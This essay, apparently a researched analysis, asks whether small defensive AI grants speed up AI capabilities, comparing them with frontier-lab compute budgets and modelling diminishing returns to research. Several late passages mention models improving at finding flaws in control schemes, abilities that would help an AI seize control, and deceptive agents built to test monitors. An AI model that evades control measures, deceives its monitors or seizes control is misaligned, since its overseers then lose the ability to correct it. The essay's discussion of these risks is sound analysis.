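# Do Small Defensive AI Projects Advance AI Capabilities When Frontier Labs Spend Billions?

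## What does the argument claim, and where does it come from?

Defensive AI projects are efforts to protect people or systems from harms that AI causes or worsens. Some teams build software that finds security flaws before attackers do, and others build systems to detect new pathogens early. Their grants are usually very small compared with the budgets of frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general AI models. Because many defensive projects improve or adapt AI systems, critics ask whether they also speed up AI development overall. Funders often answer that a project of a few million dollars is too small to matter.

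Suppose a funder is considering a $2 million grant for an AI tool that finds and patches flaws in hospital software, because attackers can use AI to search for the same flaws. An adviser objects that the grant will also advance AI. To make the tool work, the team will have to get a language model to read unfamiliar code, carry out long tasks without supervision and check its own results, and these skills are useful far outside hospitals. The funder replies that frontier labs already spend billions of dollars on the same skills, and that nobody could detect the effect of $2 million more.

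The two are arguing about capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do. A capability is general if it is useful across many tasks, as programming is, and specialized if it belongs to one field, like recognizing a fault in an infusion pump's software. The adviser worries mostly about general capabilities. Both accept that the tool would improve AI in some respect, but they disagree about the project's marginal contribution, which is the difference it makes to capabilities compared with a world in which nobody funded it. One way to express that difference is as acceleration, meaning how much sooner a given level of capabilities arrives because of the project, in hours, days or weeks.

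Timing matters because such grants follow a strategy called differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, applies this idea to software security in its 2025 foreword to a collection of project proposals. AI could break into sensitive computer systems, but it could also find and patch their weaknesses, so which ability comes first may matter a great deal. A project that brought both a defense and general capabilities forward by a year would leave that order unchanged. Even a cautious funder might accept a project that brought the defense forward by a year and general capabilities by a few hours.

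### The premises

Written out in steps, the funder's reply runs as follows.

1. The project's budget is a tiny share of total spending on AI.
2. Progress in capabilities follows total effort, with diminishing returns, so that each added dollar or researcher yields less than the one before.
3. The project's team is not trying to advance capabilities, so its dollars should do no more for them than the average dollar of AI spending, and probably less.
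4. Therefore the project's marginal contribution to capabilities is negligible.

The first premise is simple arithmetic. Against $10 billion of AI spending, $2 million is 0.02 percent. By itself this is a fact about money, and it takes the second premise to turn it into a limit on progress. If returns diminish, the last dollars spent achieve less than the average dollar did, and a project that adds 0.02 percent to total effort adds at most 0.02 percent to progress. In symbols, let P(E) be the progress that total effort E produces and let b be the project's budget. As long as P grows ever more slowly and does not start below zero,

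P(E + b) − P(E) ≤ (b / E) × P(E).

If progress grew with the square root of effort, for example, the project would add only about 0.01 percent.

This limit holds only if a dollar of the project's money advances capabilities as much as an average dollar of AI spending, which is why the argument needs the third premise. The targeting multiplier is how many times as much the project's dollar advances them. A multiplier of one leaves the limit at 0.02 percent, one tenth lowers it to 0.002 percent, and 100 raises it to 2 percent, which few people would call negligible. The funder therefore has to judge what the team will do with the money, as well as how much money there is. Parts of the hospital project suggest a low multiplier, such as cataloging old medical devices or testing patches with their manufacturers. A new method for keeping a model reliable over a long task could have a much higher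 one. The team's intentions are some evidence about the multiplier, but a group can discover a generally useful method while trying to do something else.

In the conclusion, a "negligible" effect may be above zero but is too small to matter compared with what the project does for defense. People who disagree about the danger of faster AI progress will disagree about how small that is.

### Small share and replaceability

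Funders often support the same conclusion by arguing that the work is replaceable, meaning that others would soon have done it anyway. This argument is easy to confuse with the small-share claim because both imply a low marginal contribution. But the small-share claim depends on the project's size relative to all other work and on how progress responds to effort, while replaceability depends on what others would have done without the project, which can't be determined from budgets.

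A project can account for a small share of AI spending and still be hard to replace. Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) gives an example from 2020, when a team under the researcher Paul Christiano published work that used people's judgments to train a language model to summarize Reddit posts. The project accounted for a minute part of AI spending at the time. Yet Cotra thought it reasonably likely that, without Christiano, a human-feedback paper of similar scale and quality would not have appeared for another year or so. How much that line of research later sped up AI is disputed. Delaying one paper by a year would not delay AI as a whole by a year, so the example does not refute the small-share claim. It does show that a funder cannot infer from a project's small budget that somebody else was about to do the same work.

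Conversely, a lab can account for a large share of AI research spending and still be highly replaceable. Suppose two rival labs each account for a quarter of the world's spending and are training nearly identical models. If one stopped, the other would reach the same capabilities a few weeks later.

Defensive tools probably vary a good deal in how replaceable they are. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt expect market forces to supply valuable AI applications fairly soon after they become technically possible. They think outside funding might speed up the most obviously profitable applications by only weeks or months, but might speed up those that are harder to envision or have weaker commercial incentives by many months or even years. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) also raises the concern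 that a donor's investment may simply displace equivalent work that the market would have paid for.

That worry points to a problem with using the replaceability claim to defend a grant. If another company would have built the hospital tool within a month, the grant does little to advance AI capabilities, but it also does little to help hospitals. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* (2025), an article by Zershaaneh Qureshi for the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, accordingly treats "it might get developed anyway" as a reason to doubt that the work is worth doing, and discusses the fear of speeding up dangerous AI under a separate heading. The small-share claim avoids this problem because the same $2 million can be a trivial part of AI spending and a large part of total spending on patching hospital software.

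A funder can still use both claims by applying them to different parts of the project. The labs may develop the general skills the tool needs, such as reading code, with or without the grant. But perhaps nobody else plans to pay for adapting those skills to hospital equipment. If so, only the part of the grant that protects patients would be hard to replace. 80,000 Hours similarly urges people to look for gaps in the market. Whether a given project divides this neatly depends on its work plan.

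### From safety research to defensive tools

The argument developed in debates about alignment research, the part of AI safety concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend. Cotra had proposed that researchers take models that already outperform some people at a task, such as giving health advice, and work out how to make them as helpful as possible at it. She considered the objection that impressive results would attract more investment in building bigger models. She answered in part that spending on AI as a whole was tens of billions of dollars a year, roughly a hundred times the spending on the kind of alignment work she was proposing, and that she expected the larger figure to grow faster in the short term.

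She did not think this settled the matter. She conceded that exciting demonstrations are much more likely to attract investment than written arguments are, and the concern made her somewhat less enthusiastic about the proposal, largely out of deference to people who worried about it more. A demonstration affects capabilities through the investment it attracts from others, and its own budget is a poor guide to how large that investment will be.

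Readers of the 2021 post soon questioned the comparison. One objection was that alignment researchers might be working unusually close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. If so, most of those tens of billions should be left out of the comparison, because little of the money went to work that close to AGI. A reader who favored Cotra's proposal doubted that the effect was large. This reader argued that if alignment work advanced capabilities more effectively than the industry's own research, companies would be making a mistake by not already doing it, whatever they thought about safety. The reader expected work optimized for alignment to be worse, on average, at advancing capabilities.

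That reply is the best general support for the third premise, and its strength depends on how well companies know their own interests. An outsider is unlikely to find a cheap and valuable method that everyone else has missed in a mature field with many competitors, but this is less surprising in a young field whose researchers are still guessing which methods will work.

In 2023 Christiano, defending research on human feedback that he had helped to lead, said he generally expected incidental capabilities progress from safety research to be a small part of total progress. He reasoned that safety researchers are a small fraction of the people working on AI, that they are not concentrating on speeding it up, and that returns diminish when many people work on the same problems at once. These are the premises listed above, applied to people instead of dollars. Christiano added that the details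 of a particular case could overturn this expectation. He also made the replaceability claim, arguing that as human feedback became more important, it also became more certain that somebody would have developed it. His involvement in the research is a reason to look closely at the case, but it does not weaken the general reasoning.

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from the same period, drew a different conclusion from the same imbalance. It compared about 300 alignment researchers with some 100,000 people working on capabilities, and argued that far too few people were working on alignment. Both conclusions can be true, because a field can be too small to accelerate AI and also too small to make it safe. But anyone who wants the safety field to grow a hundredfold cannot keep relying on its present size as evidence that it won't accelerate AI.

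By 2025 writers were applying the argument to protective tools outside alignment research. Forethought judged that applications peripheral to core AI progress, such as automated negotiation tools, would have very little net effect on when transformative AI arrives. 80,000 Hours stated the argument most plainly in an article about AI for forecasting, fact-checking and negotiation. It acknowledged that such projects might add to the hype around AI, but said the effects would probably be "very insignificant compared to the billions of dollars already being invested" in building AGI. That sentence covers only hype and the investment it attracts, not the possibility that one of these projects invents a method the labs want. The article separately recommends choosing applications that do not contribute directly to dangerous capabilities.

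IFP also remarked that almost any proposal looks small next to private investment in AI research and development. It was discussing how ambitious such projects can hope to be, and it drew no conclusion about capabilities. The observation that defensive projects are small is common, but it becomes the small-share argument only with the premises about returns and aims.

A 2026 exchange over *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* qualified the argument in a way that also applies to defensive work. The post opposes efforts to make AI better at the skills alignment researchers need, such as philosophical reasoning, partly because those skills could also speed up AI research in general. A commenter replied that AI companies already try so hard to train general capabilities that outsiders' incidental contributions to them are not a very large worry. The commenter was more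 concerned about abilities that would help an AI system seize control but are far from what companies are trying to train. Nobody is working directly on those abilities, so a small group could plausibly have a large effect on them.

The same reasoning applies to the hospital tool. Two million dollars is almost nothing compared with world investment in AI that writes code, but it might be much of the money ever spent on teaching AI to find flaws in infusion pumps, a skill attackers would also value. The small-share claim is most secure for general capabilities, and a funder who extends it to a neglected specialized capability has to measure the share again for that capability.

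The third premise also changes when the argument is applied to defensive projects instead of alignment research. Alignment researchers often study how to train models, so a lab can use their results directly in its next product. A team that applies an existing model to hospital software has fewer chances to discover something a lab could use that way. The premise is therefore easier to support for many defensive projects than it was in the debates of 2021 and 2023, but calling a project "defensive" doesn't make it easier to support if the project develops new training methods.

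### Three objections

Critics of the small-share claim raise three main objections. A technique from a $2 million project can spread to every lab and improve models that cost billions. An open release of a project's code, data, methods or trained model can help companies, governments or criminals with far smaller budgets than the labs. And a small project can change what the labs work on, for instance by publishing a test that developers compete to pass.

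## How large is the spending gap, and which spending is the right comparison?

Anthropic alone now spends about $10 billion on computing in three months. Its accounts became public in 2026 because it planned to sell shares to the public and had to file a prospectus (Form S-1). Its compute and infrastructure bill for the third quarter was $9.9 billion, Dina reported in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (2026), citing an amended version of the filing. That was more than the bill for the entire first half of the year, which was $8.945 billion according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), nearly four times as much as in the first half of 2025.

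Anthropic's total operating expenses were larger, at $17.5 billion for the quarter, but they included $2 billion in non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations, as Nolan noted in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Those charges don't advance AI, so the compute bill is the better starting point. Personnel cost much less than computing, at $1.711 billion for the quarter, of which $1.1 billion was paid in stock.

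Anthropic's computing costs are close to $40 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, up from $433 million in 2023, according to Josh You's November 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's computing costs have been tripling each year. The company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

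The gap will probably widen. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, most of it for compute and infrastructure. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, the company proposed to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. That would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees, enough for about 30,000 grants of $2 million.

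Advocates of the small-share claim sometimes cite an even larger figure, the capital spending of the large cloud companies, which build and equip most of the world's data centers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the expected total for the year at nearly $700 billion, including data center leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) forecast that AI capital spending across the whole industry would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, almost 1 percent of world economic output.

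These totals are a poor basis for comparison. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies, so adding the labs' bills to the cloud companies' capital spending counts some of the same chips twice. Much of the hardware also never serves a frontier lab. By Epoch AI's estimate, the five best-equipped labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. About half of Google's computing power went to its cloud business, and outside analysts thought that in mid-2025 Meta was using roughly half of its own to choose posts and advertisements for its users. Spending on a new data center that ranks videos does not fund the search for better ways to train language models, so it is the wrong spending to compare with a small project's.

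### Research compute

Even within a lab, a large part of the compute bill pays for inference, which means answering customers' questions. The relevant part is research compute, the computing power used for experiments and training. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, of which $4.1 billion went to research compute, $2.7 billion to inference, and $2.9 billion to staff and everything else. The estimate rests partly on a projection Anthropic made that December, and Epoch AI calls its figures for the company somewhat speculative. OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and customers in 2025.

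A lab uses research compute first for many experiments, to learn which designs, data and training methods work, and then for a final training run, which produces the model it releases. Newspaper accounts of a model's training cost usually refer to the final run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, asked what share of research compute spending goes to that run.

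They had an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI in 2024, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had just disclosed their research compute spending in order to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange. For those two, Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the amount of arithmetic involved, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP):

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

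Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Denain and Wu assumed 15 to 35 percent for most training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. They compared each company's spending over one year with the models it released in the year starting one quarter later, because a lab pays for a model some months before releasing it.

At three companies of very different sizes, most of the money spent on research compute went to something other than final training runs. Final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending of about $5 billion, 12.3 percent of Z.ai's $216 million and 22.6 percent of MiniMax's $141 million. The MiniMax figure is the least certain, because about 40 percent of the company's estimated training cost came from one video model, for which the plausible range ran from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out that model's family would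 lower MiniMax's share to about 12 percent. Chips also sit idle more often during experiments, between runs or after failed jobs, so experiments make up a smaller share of the computation performed than of the spending.

This matters for the small-share claim because labs find out what works through experiments. A defensive project that happens to discover a better training method adds to the same stock of tested ideas, rather than to the final run, which mostly carries out decisions the lab has already made. Comparing a $2 million grant with the roughly $500 million that OpenAI spent on final runs in 2024 therefore uses a denominator about ten times too small, and comparing it with $700 billion of capital spending uses one that is far too large.

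These figures allow a rough estimate for 2026. If OpenAI still gives half of its computing to research, that is $25 billion of the $50 billion. Anthropic's split is harder to guess. About 60 percent of its compute spending went to research in 2025, but its revenue has since risen from $4.5 billion in a year to $17 billion in a quarter, and serving more customers takes more chips. If research now gets between one third and 60 percent, it receives $13 billion to $24 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. The two labs together would then be spending $38 billion to $49 billion on research, with perhaps a tenth of that going to final runs. Forty billion dollars is a reasonable round number, and a cautious one, since it leaves out Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceX's AI division and every Chinese developer. Two million dollars is 0.005 percent of that.

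### Defensive budgets

Defensive spending is much smaller and much harder to add up. Defensive work is often funded through budgets for hospital computing, public health or network security, where nobody labels it as a response to AI. The money funders announce for AI safety, meanwhile, often pays for alignment research, which is only sometimes defensive.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, has funded both kinds. Its Systemic Safety Grants offered up to £200,000 (about $270,000) per project for research on protecting society as AI spreads into areas such as health care and energy. Its Alignment Project opened in July 2025 with £15 million (about $20 million) from the government and outside partners for alignment research. These sums are typical of the field, where projects get a few hundred thousand or a few million dollars each.

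The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, works on a much larger scale. In October 2025 it announced that it would commit $25 billion to health research and what it calls AI resilience, which includes protection against risks from AI. It gave one sum for both areas and no timetable, so its annual defensive budget cannot be calculated from the announcement.

The table sets a $2 million grant beside the figures so far. Annual rates for Anthropic multiply its third quarter by four.

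| Spending | Amount | What the figure includes | Multiple of a $2 million grant | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud companies' capital spending, 2026 | nearly $700 billion | Data centers, equipment, leases, power contracts and upkeep, for all customers | 350,000 | Axios |
| OpenAI's compute, 2026 | about $50 billion | Experiments, training and inference | 25,000 | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure, annual rate | about $40 billion | Experiments, training and inference | 20,000 | Dina |
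| Research compute at both labs, 2026 | about $40 billion | Experiments and training, without inference | 20,000 | Calculated above |
| Anthropic's personnel, annual rate | $6.8 billion | All staff, including pay in stock | 3,400 | Dina |
| OpenAI's final training runs, 2024 | about $0.5 billion | Only the runs that produced released models | 250 | Denain and Wu |
| Z.ai's research compute, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | Rented computing for experiments and training | 108 | Denain and Wu |
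| UK Alignment Project at its opening | about $20 million | A whole program of grants for alignment research | 10 | Funder's announcement |
| One UK Systemic Safety Grant, at most | about $0.27 million | A single project | 0.13 | Funder's announcement |

The gap is enormous for a single grant, whichever frontier row is used, but smaller for a whole field. If the OpenAI Foundation gave half of its $25 billion to resilience and spent it evenly over ten years, it would spend $1.25 billion a year, or about 3 percent of what the two labs spend on research compute. The half share and the ten-year period are both guesses, and much of the money would presumably go to things like laboratory equipment that have no bearing on AI capabilities. But 3 percent is 600 times the share of the $2 million grant, and a funder on that scale would have to consider the combined effect of a hundred similar projects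 rather than defend them by pointing out that each is tiny.

Cotra and *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* give older ratios of roughly 100 to one and 330 to one. These also describe an entire line of work, and neither counts defensive projects outside alignment. They are a better guide to how a large funder might affect the pace of AI than to how one grant might.

### Chips and people

Dollars are an imperfect measure of the things that produce new capabilities. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of its third-quarter compute under short-term commitments, which it says cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30 percent during the year. Part of the growth in the labs' spending has therefore bought no additional computing.

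Counting chips instead of dollars avoids this problem. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 gave OpenAI the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Google DeepMind had 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's frontier lab about 1 million and SpaceX's 0.6 million. The ranges are wide, especially for Google DeepMind, whose figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. A project that spent all of its $2 million on renting H100s, at the prices Denain and Wu assumed, could run between 75 and 150 of them for a year. That is about 0.002 percent of the five labs' total. If the labs used half of their chips for research, the project would have about 0.004 percent of that half, close to the share measured in money.

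A more serious doubt is whether computing power is the right input to count. People think of the experiments, and a grant that pays for three talented researchers may contribute more ideas than its share of chips suggests. Anthropic's personnel costs are $6.8 billion a year, about a sixth of the $40 billion for research compute, so the $2 million grant is a larger share of them, 0.03 percent. Leaving out stock pay, which depends heavily on the company's valuation, would raise that to about 0.08 percent. Leaving out employees who sell software or negotiate leases, who should not count either, would raise it further. But this is one company's payroll, and adding the researchers at every other lab would lower the share.

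Labs can now also use their own models to write code and run experiments, so some of their computing expense covers work they would once have paid people to do. A comparison based only on people is therefore less convincing than it was when Cotra and her critics were arguing in 2021.

Comparing the grant with spending on people instead of chips makes its share about sixteen times larger, but the grant is still less than a tenth of a percent of a single lab's cash payroll. An adviser who worries that it will have a large effect on general capabilities would have to show either that this team's work is worth hundreds of times as much per dollar as the average, or that the comparison covers the wrong field.

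### Biology and other specialized fields

A lab's $25 billion for research mostly supports general language models. If a defensive project trains a biology model, it makes sense to compare its spending with what others spend on biology models. Epoch AI lists biology among the other uses of the world's AI computing power, along with robotics, recommendation systems, and image and sound generation, but does not attempt a breakdown.

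The cost of one well-known model, Evo 2, gives a sense of scale. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization in California, released it with several partners in February 2025, and anyone can download it. Evo 2 was trained on DNA sequences instead of text, and it can predict the effects of genetic changes and write new sequences. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters.

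A common estimate of the arithmetic in a training run is six times the number of parameters times the number of units of data, which comes to about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP here. At 25 percent utilization and $2 per chip-hour, Denain and Wu's formula gives about 2.5 million chip-hours and a cost of about $5 million. The low and high ends of their assumptions give $2.7 million and $12.5 million.

A $2 million grant would be about 40 percent of the cost of the final training run for a model like Evo 2, and the UK institute's maximum of £200,000 would be around 5 percent. The comparison should also include the cost of experiments. If experiments took the same proportion of the budget as at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the research compute behind such a model would have cost between $22 million and $52 million, and the $2 million grant would be 4 to 9 percent of that. A nonprofit lab may well experiment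 less than a company, which would make the grant's share larger. With either assumption, the share is around a thousand times what it was for general capabilities.

Other groups also train biological models, including universities, drug companies and Google DeepMind, which built the protein-structure model AlphaFold. If there were ten efforts as expensive as this one in a year, the grant would be less than 1 percent of the total. That is still at least a hundred times its share of research compute at the two labs. The percentage may also understate the grant's share of the spending that matters to a funder, because the relevant capability is usually narrower than "biology." A project might train a model to recognize dangerous changes in one family of viruses, and a couple of million dollars could easily be most of what is spent on that worldwide.

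The same calculation shows how easily this could change. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. Running all of them at the assumed utilization would have completed Evo 2's training run in about an hour and a half. No lab could divide a single run so finely in practice, but frontier labs have enough computing power to enter such a field. They stay out because they have other priorities or lack the data and the biologists. A grant's share of a specialized field is therefore large only as long as the labs stay out, and a funder's estimate of that share may be well off a year later.

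Denain and Wu's two smaller companies are an intermediate case. Z.ai trained general language models on a research compute budget of $216 million, and a $2 million grant would equal almost 1 percent of that. Results that have no value to OpenAI could matter more to a developer of that size. Whether the results reach such developers depends on what the project publishes and how far those developers are behind the leading labs.

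Defensive funders often want to provide a large share of the work in a specialized field. A grant that provides 9 percent of the effort to detect new pathogens may bring better detection noticeably closer. A large share is a concern when the protective skill is hard to separate from the harmful one. A model that predicts which mutations make a virus more dangerous can help a public health agency decide what to look for, but it might also help somebody who wants to make such a virus. Collecting sewage samples for sequencing raises no comparable problem, even when the same grant pays for both.

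### Dangerous capabilities that labs are not pursuing

A small project may have its largest effects on dangerous capabilities that nobody else is working on, as the commenter in the 2026 exchange on alignment-relevant skills warned. The commenter's example was finding flaws in control schemes, the monitoring and restrictions that developers use to keep an AI system from doing harm even if it tries to. A small group could probably make models much better at finding these flaws.

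If others spend S on a capability and the project spends b, the project's share of the total spending is b / (S + b). Money that frontier labs spend on other things does not count toward S. With S at $40 billion and b at $2 million, the share is 0.005 percent. With S at $2 million, it is 50 percent, and as S approaches zero, it approaches 100 percent.

A critic in the exchange said that people who want to speed up safety-relevant skills tend to describe the work as very tractable because the labs neglect it. When asked about side effects, these people reply that AI progress is hard to influence because billions of dollars have already gone into finding every easy improvement. The critic found it hard to believe both claims while also accepting that safety-relevant skills overlap with other AI skills.

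The commenter answered with a thought experiment about Ainu, an indigenous language of Japan that very few people still speak. One of its last speakers could surely make language models much better at Ainu by giving them text and corrections, and the models could then debate ethics in it. That skill overlaps heavily with debating ethics in English, but nobody would expect the speaker to make models noticeably better at the English version, which they have already practiced on vast amounts of text. So improving a neglected skill can be easy and still do little for a well-funded skill, even when the two have a good deal in common.

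This answer is convincing when the project contributes data, but weaker when it contributes a method, because other developers can apply the method to skills the original team never considered. The commenter granted that techniques tend to carry over between fields. As for data, the commenter reported that capabilities researchers usually expect a modest amount of training on one kind of task to have little effect on distant tasks. This report is secondhand, though the researchers have commercial reasons to pay attention to exceptions.

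The example of control schemes is uncomfortable for defensive funders because testing a defense often means building the attack. To test whether its monitoring software can catch a deceptive AI agent, a team needs an agent that is good at deceiving it. The hospital team might train a model to break into infusion pumps to check that its patches hold up. In both cases, the team may have no competitors on the dangerous part of the work, so it could account for nearly all the progress on that part while spending a few hundred thousand dollars.

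## How much sooner would capabilities arrive if progress followed spending?

If the speed of AI progress depended only on research spending, a $10 million defensive project would make later capabilities arrive less than two hours sooner. The calculation uses only the project's share of spending and the strength of diminishing returns.

Let E be the world's annual spending on AI research, and suppose that the speed of progress is proportional to E raised to a power λ (lambda), which is 1 or less if returns don't increase:

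speed = k × E^λ.

The constant k sets the units and cancels out. Doubling the spending doubles the speed if λ = 1, raises it by 41 percent if λ = 0.5, and has no effect if λ = 0.

Now a project adds a share s to this spending for one year. Spending goes from E to E × (1 + s), and the speed goes up by a factor of (1 + s)^λ, which for a small s is very close to 1 + λs. During that year the field makes 1 + λs years of ordinary progress, so it finishes λs years ahead of where it would have been:

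time saved ≈ λ × s years.

A reasonable round figure for E is $50 billion, which is the $40 billion estimated for research compute at OpenAI and Anthropic plus an allowance for researchers' pay and for other labs. Ten million dollars is 0.02 percent of E, so if λ = 1 it would save 0.02 percent of the 8,760 hours in a year, or 1.75 hours. If λ = 0.5, it would save 53 minutes. The $2 million hospital grant would save 21 minutes at most.

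A $1 billion portfolio spent in one year would be 2 percent of the total. Capabilities would arrive 7.3 days sooner if λ = 1 and 3.65 days sooner if λ = 0.5.

### How strong are diminishing returns?

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that extra researchers achieve less than the ones before them, partly because they duplicate one another's work and partly because some valuable research is hard to divide among many people. It is difficult to measure how much less they achieve.

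Economists usually estimate λ as part of an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research raises an economy's productivity:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ.

A is the level of technology, I is the amount of research, and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances, while λ measures how much more progress results from extra research at a given moment. A small grant adds a little research at a given moment, so λ is the exponent that matters here.

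Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tried to estimate both exponents in several fields. Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test proposed changes on a shared platform. They compared the number of tests per day with the reduction, from one version to the next, in the computing needed to play equally well. This gave λ = 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08. The estimate is fairly precise, but chess is a narrow problem, and developers may run more tests when the program seems to be improving, which would distort the result.

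For computer vision, the estimate of λ was 1.41, which would mean increasing returns, but the 90 percent range ran from 0.29 to 6.02. The estimate combines a single observation of progress in the field, the average time efficiency took to double, with a prior assumption centered on λ = 1, so it depends a good deal on that assumption.

Much longer records don't necessarily help. Erdil and colleagues estimated 1.33 for the US economy from 1948 to 2014, but the standard error was 0.82 and they could not rule out zero. Productivity and the number of researchers had risen together so steadily that the 67 yearly observations gave only about as much information for telling λ and β apart as three would.

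Other published values are lower. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined many economists' estimates and found an average of about 0.2, with some evidence that journals had favored certain results. Estimates tended to be higher when they measured research by labor, which makes sense because some of any extra money raises wages and prices instead of paying for more research. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, accounts for this. For money spent on AI software research, it uses λ = 0.14, which is 0.4 for the returns to labor times 0.35 for the rate at which money turns into labor, and it treats 1 as the upper end. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 for the number of researchers, an assumption borrowed from earlier economic work.

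| λ | Basis | Time saved by $10 million | Time saved by $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | *GATE*, money for AI software research | 15 minutes | 1.0 day |
| 0.2 | Sequeira and Neves, average of many estimates | 21 minutes | 1.5 days |
| 0.392 | Erdil and colleagues, chess software | 41 minutes | 2.9 days |
| 0.5 | Illustration | 53 minutes | 3.65 days |
| 0.75 | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, assumed for researchers | 1.3 hours | 5.5 days |
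| 1 | No diminishing returns | 1.75 hours | 7.3 days |
| 1.41 | Erdil and colleagues, computer vision | 2.5 hours | 10.3 days |

Recent AI papers also report "returns to research", which can be mistaken for λ but are the ratio λ/β. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts this ratio at about 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the research effort behind them have both roughly tripled each year. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. The ratio helps to determine whether progress would speed up without limit if AI systems did AI research. A funder cannot use it to calculate how many hours a grant saves, because the ratio is 1 whether λ and β are both 0.2 or both 1.

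The estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 come from Ho and Whitfill, who wrote for Epoch AI in 2025 that the debate rests on data and assumptions "shakier than most people realize." Similarly, a reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* could find no justification for its figure for diminishing returns to parallel labor. Labs could help by publishing how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI systems that do research, as Cunningham and colleagues ask them to. They found no data on the last of these.

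Nobody has a good measurement of λ for an extra dollar at a frontier lab, but this uncertainty matters fairly little for a single small project. Raising λ from the lowest value in the table to 1 increases the time saved from 15 minutes to only 1.75 hours. Even the top of the range for computer vision would give about ten and a half hours.

### The targeting multiplier

A much larger uncertainty is what the project does with its money. With a targeting multiplier of m, the formula becomes

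time saved ≈ m × λ × s years.

With λ = 1, the $10 million project makes capabilities arrive about ten minutes sooner if m is 0.1, 17.5 hours sooner if m is 10, and 7.3 days sooner if m is 100.

The objection that alignment researchers work unusually close to AGI is an argument for a high multiplier. The reader who raised it under Cotra's 2021 post credited it to Justin Shovelain. If only a tenth of the labs' research money goes to work that brings AGI closer, while all of an alignment team's work does so, the team's multiplier is 10. Comparing the project with research spending alone answers only part of this objection, because labs also do research on image generators, product features and cheaper ways to serve old models.

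The reply in 2021 was that companies would already be doing such work if it were so productive. That is a good reason to doubt that a typical safety project has a multiplier of 10, but it does not show that the multiplier is below 1. In a 2023 debate on the same question, one commenter guessed that safety researchers who ignored side effects when choosing projects would accelerate capabilities about 10 percent as much as if they had worked on capabilities directly. The commenter thought that other people concerned with AI safety would say something closer to 100 percent, and that they often seemed to assume a factor of ten for the alignment work they considered good. The commenter called this the most interesting disagreement in the debate. The estimates range from 0.1 to 10, a factor of 100, compared with a factor of seven for λ.

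These guesses are all about safety research. Defensive projects in general probably have lower multipliers on average, though a team that trains its own models could be anywhere in the range.

The lowest figures in the table may also be too low for projects with unusual approaches. A λ of 0.14 describes adding money to the same mix of work that everyone else is doing. A team with an unusual approach may duplicate nobody's work, so crowding is a poor reason to discount its results. If its dollars achieve as much as the average dollar, rather than the next dollar at a crowded lab, its multiplier is 1 ÷ 0.14, or about 7, and the time saved returns to 1.75 hours. A funder who praises a project for its originality should therefore not also apply a low λ to it.

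To make capabilities arrive a week sooner, the $10 million project would need a multiplier of about 96 if λ = 1, and about 190 if λ = 0.5. Few projects can be that productive on average, though a rare discovery might be.

### Does an early gain compound?

The calculation so far assumes that an hour saved this year brings later capabilities forward by only an hour. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a 2023 post, disputes this. Responding partly to Christiano's claim that safety research adds little to capabilities, it argues that progress often looks exponential until a line of research runs out, so a small early push can have large effects later. In its graph of two rising curves, the one that starts slightly higher reaches the level of the first "lethal" AGI years before the other.

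Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who had worked at DeepMind, objected that the push in the graph was large, equal to the progress everyone else would make in a third to a half of the remaining time. He thought an effect of that size would require something like a training method that matched GPT-3's performance with the computing power of GPT-2, its much smaller predecessor.

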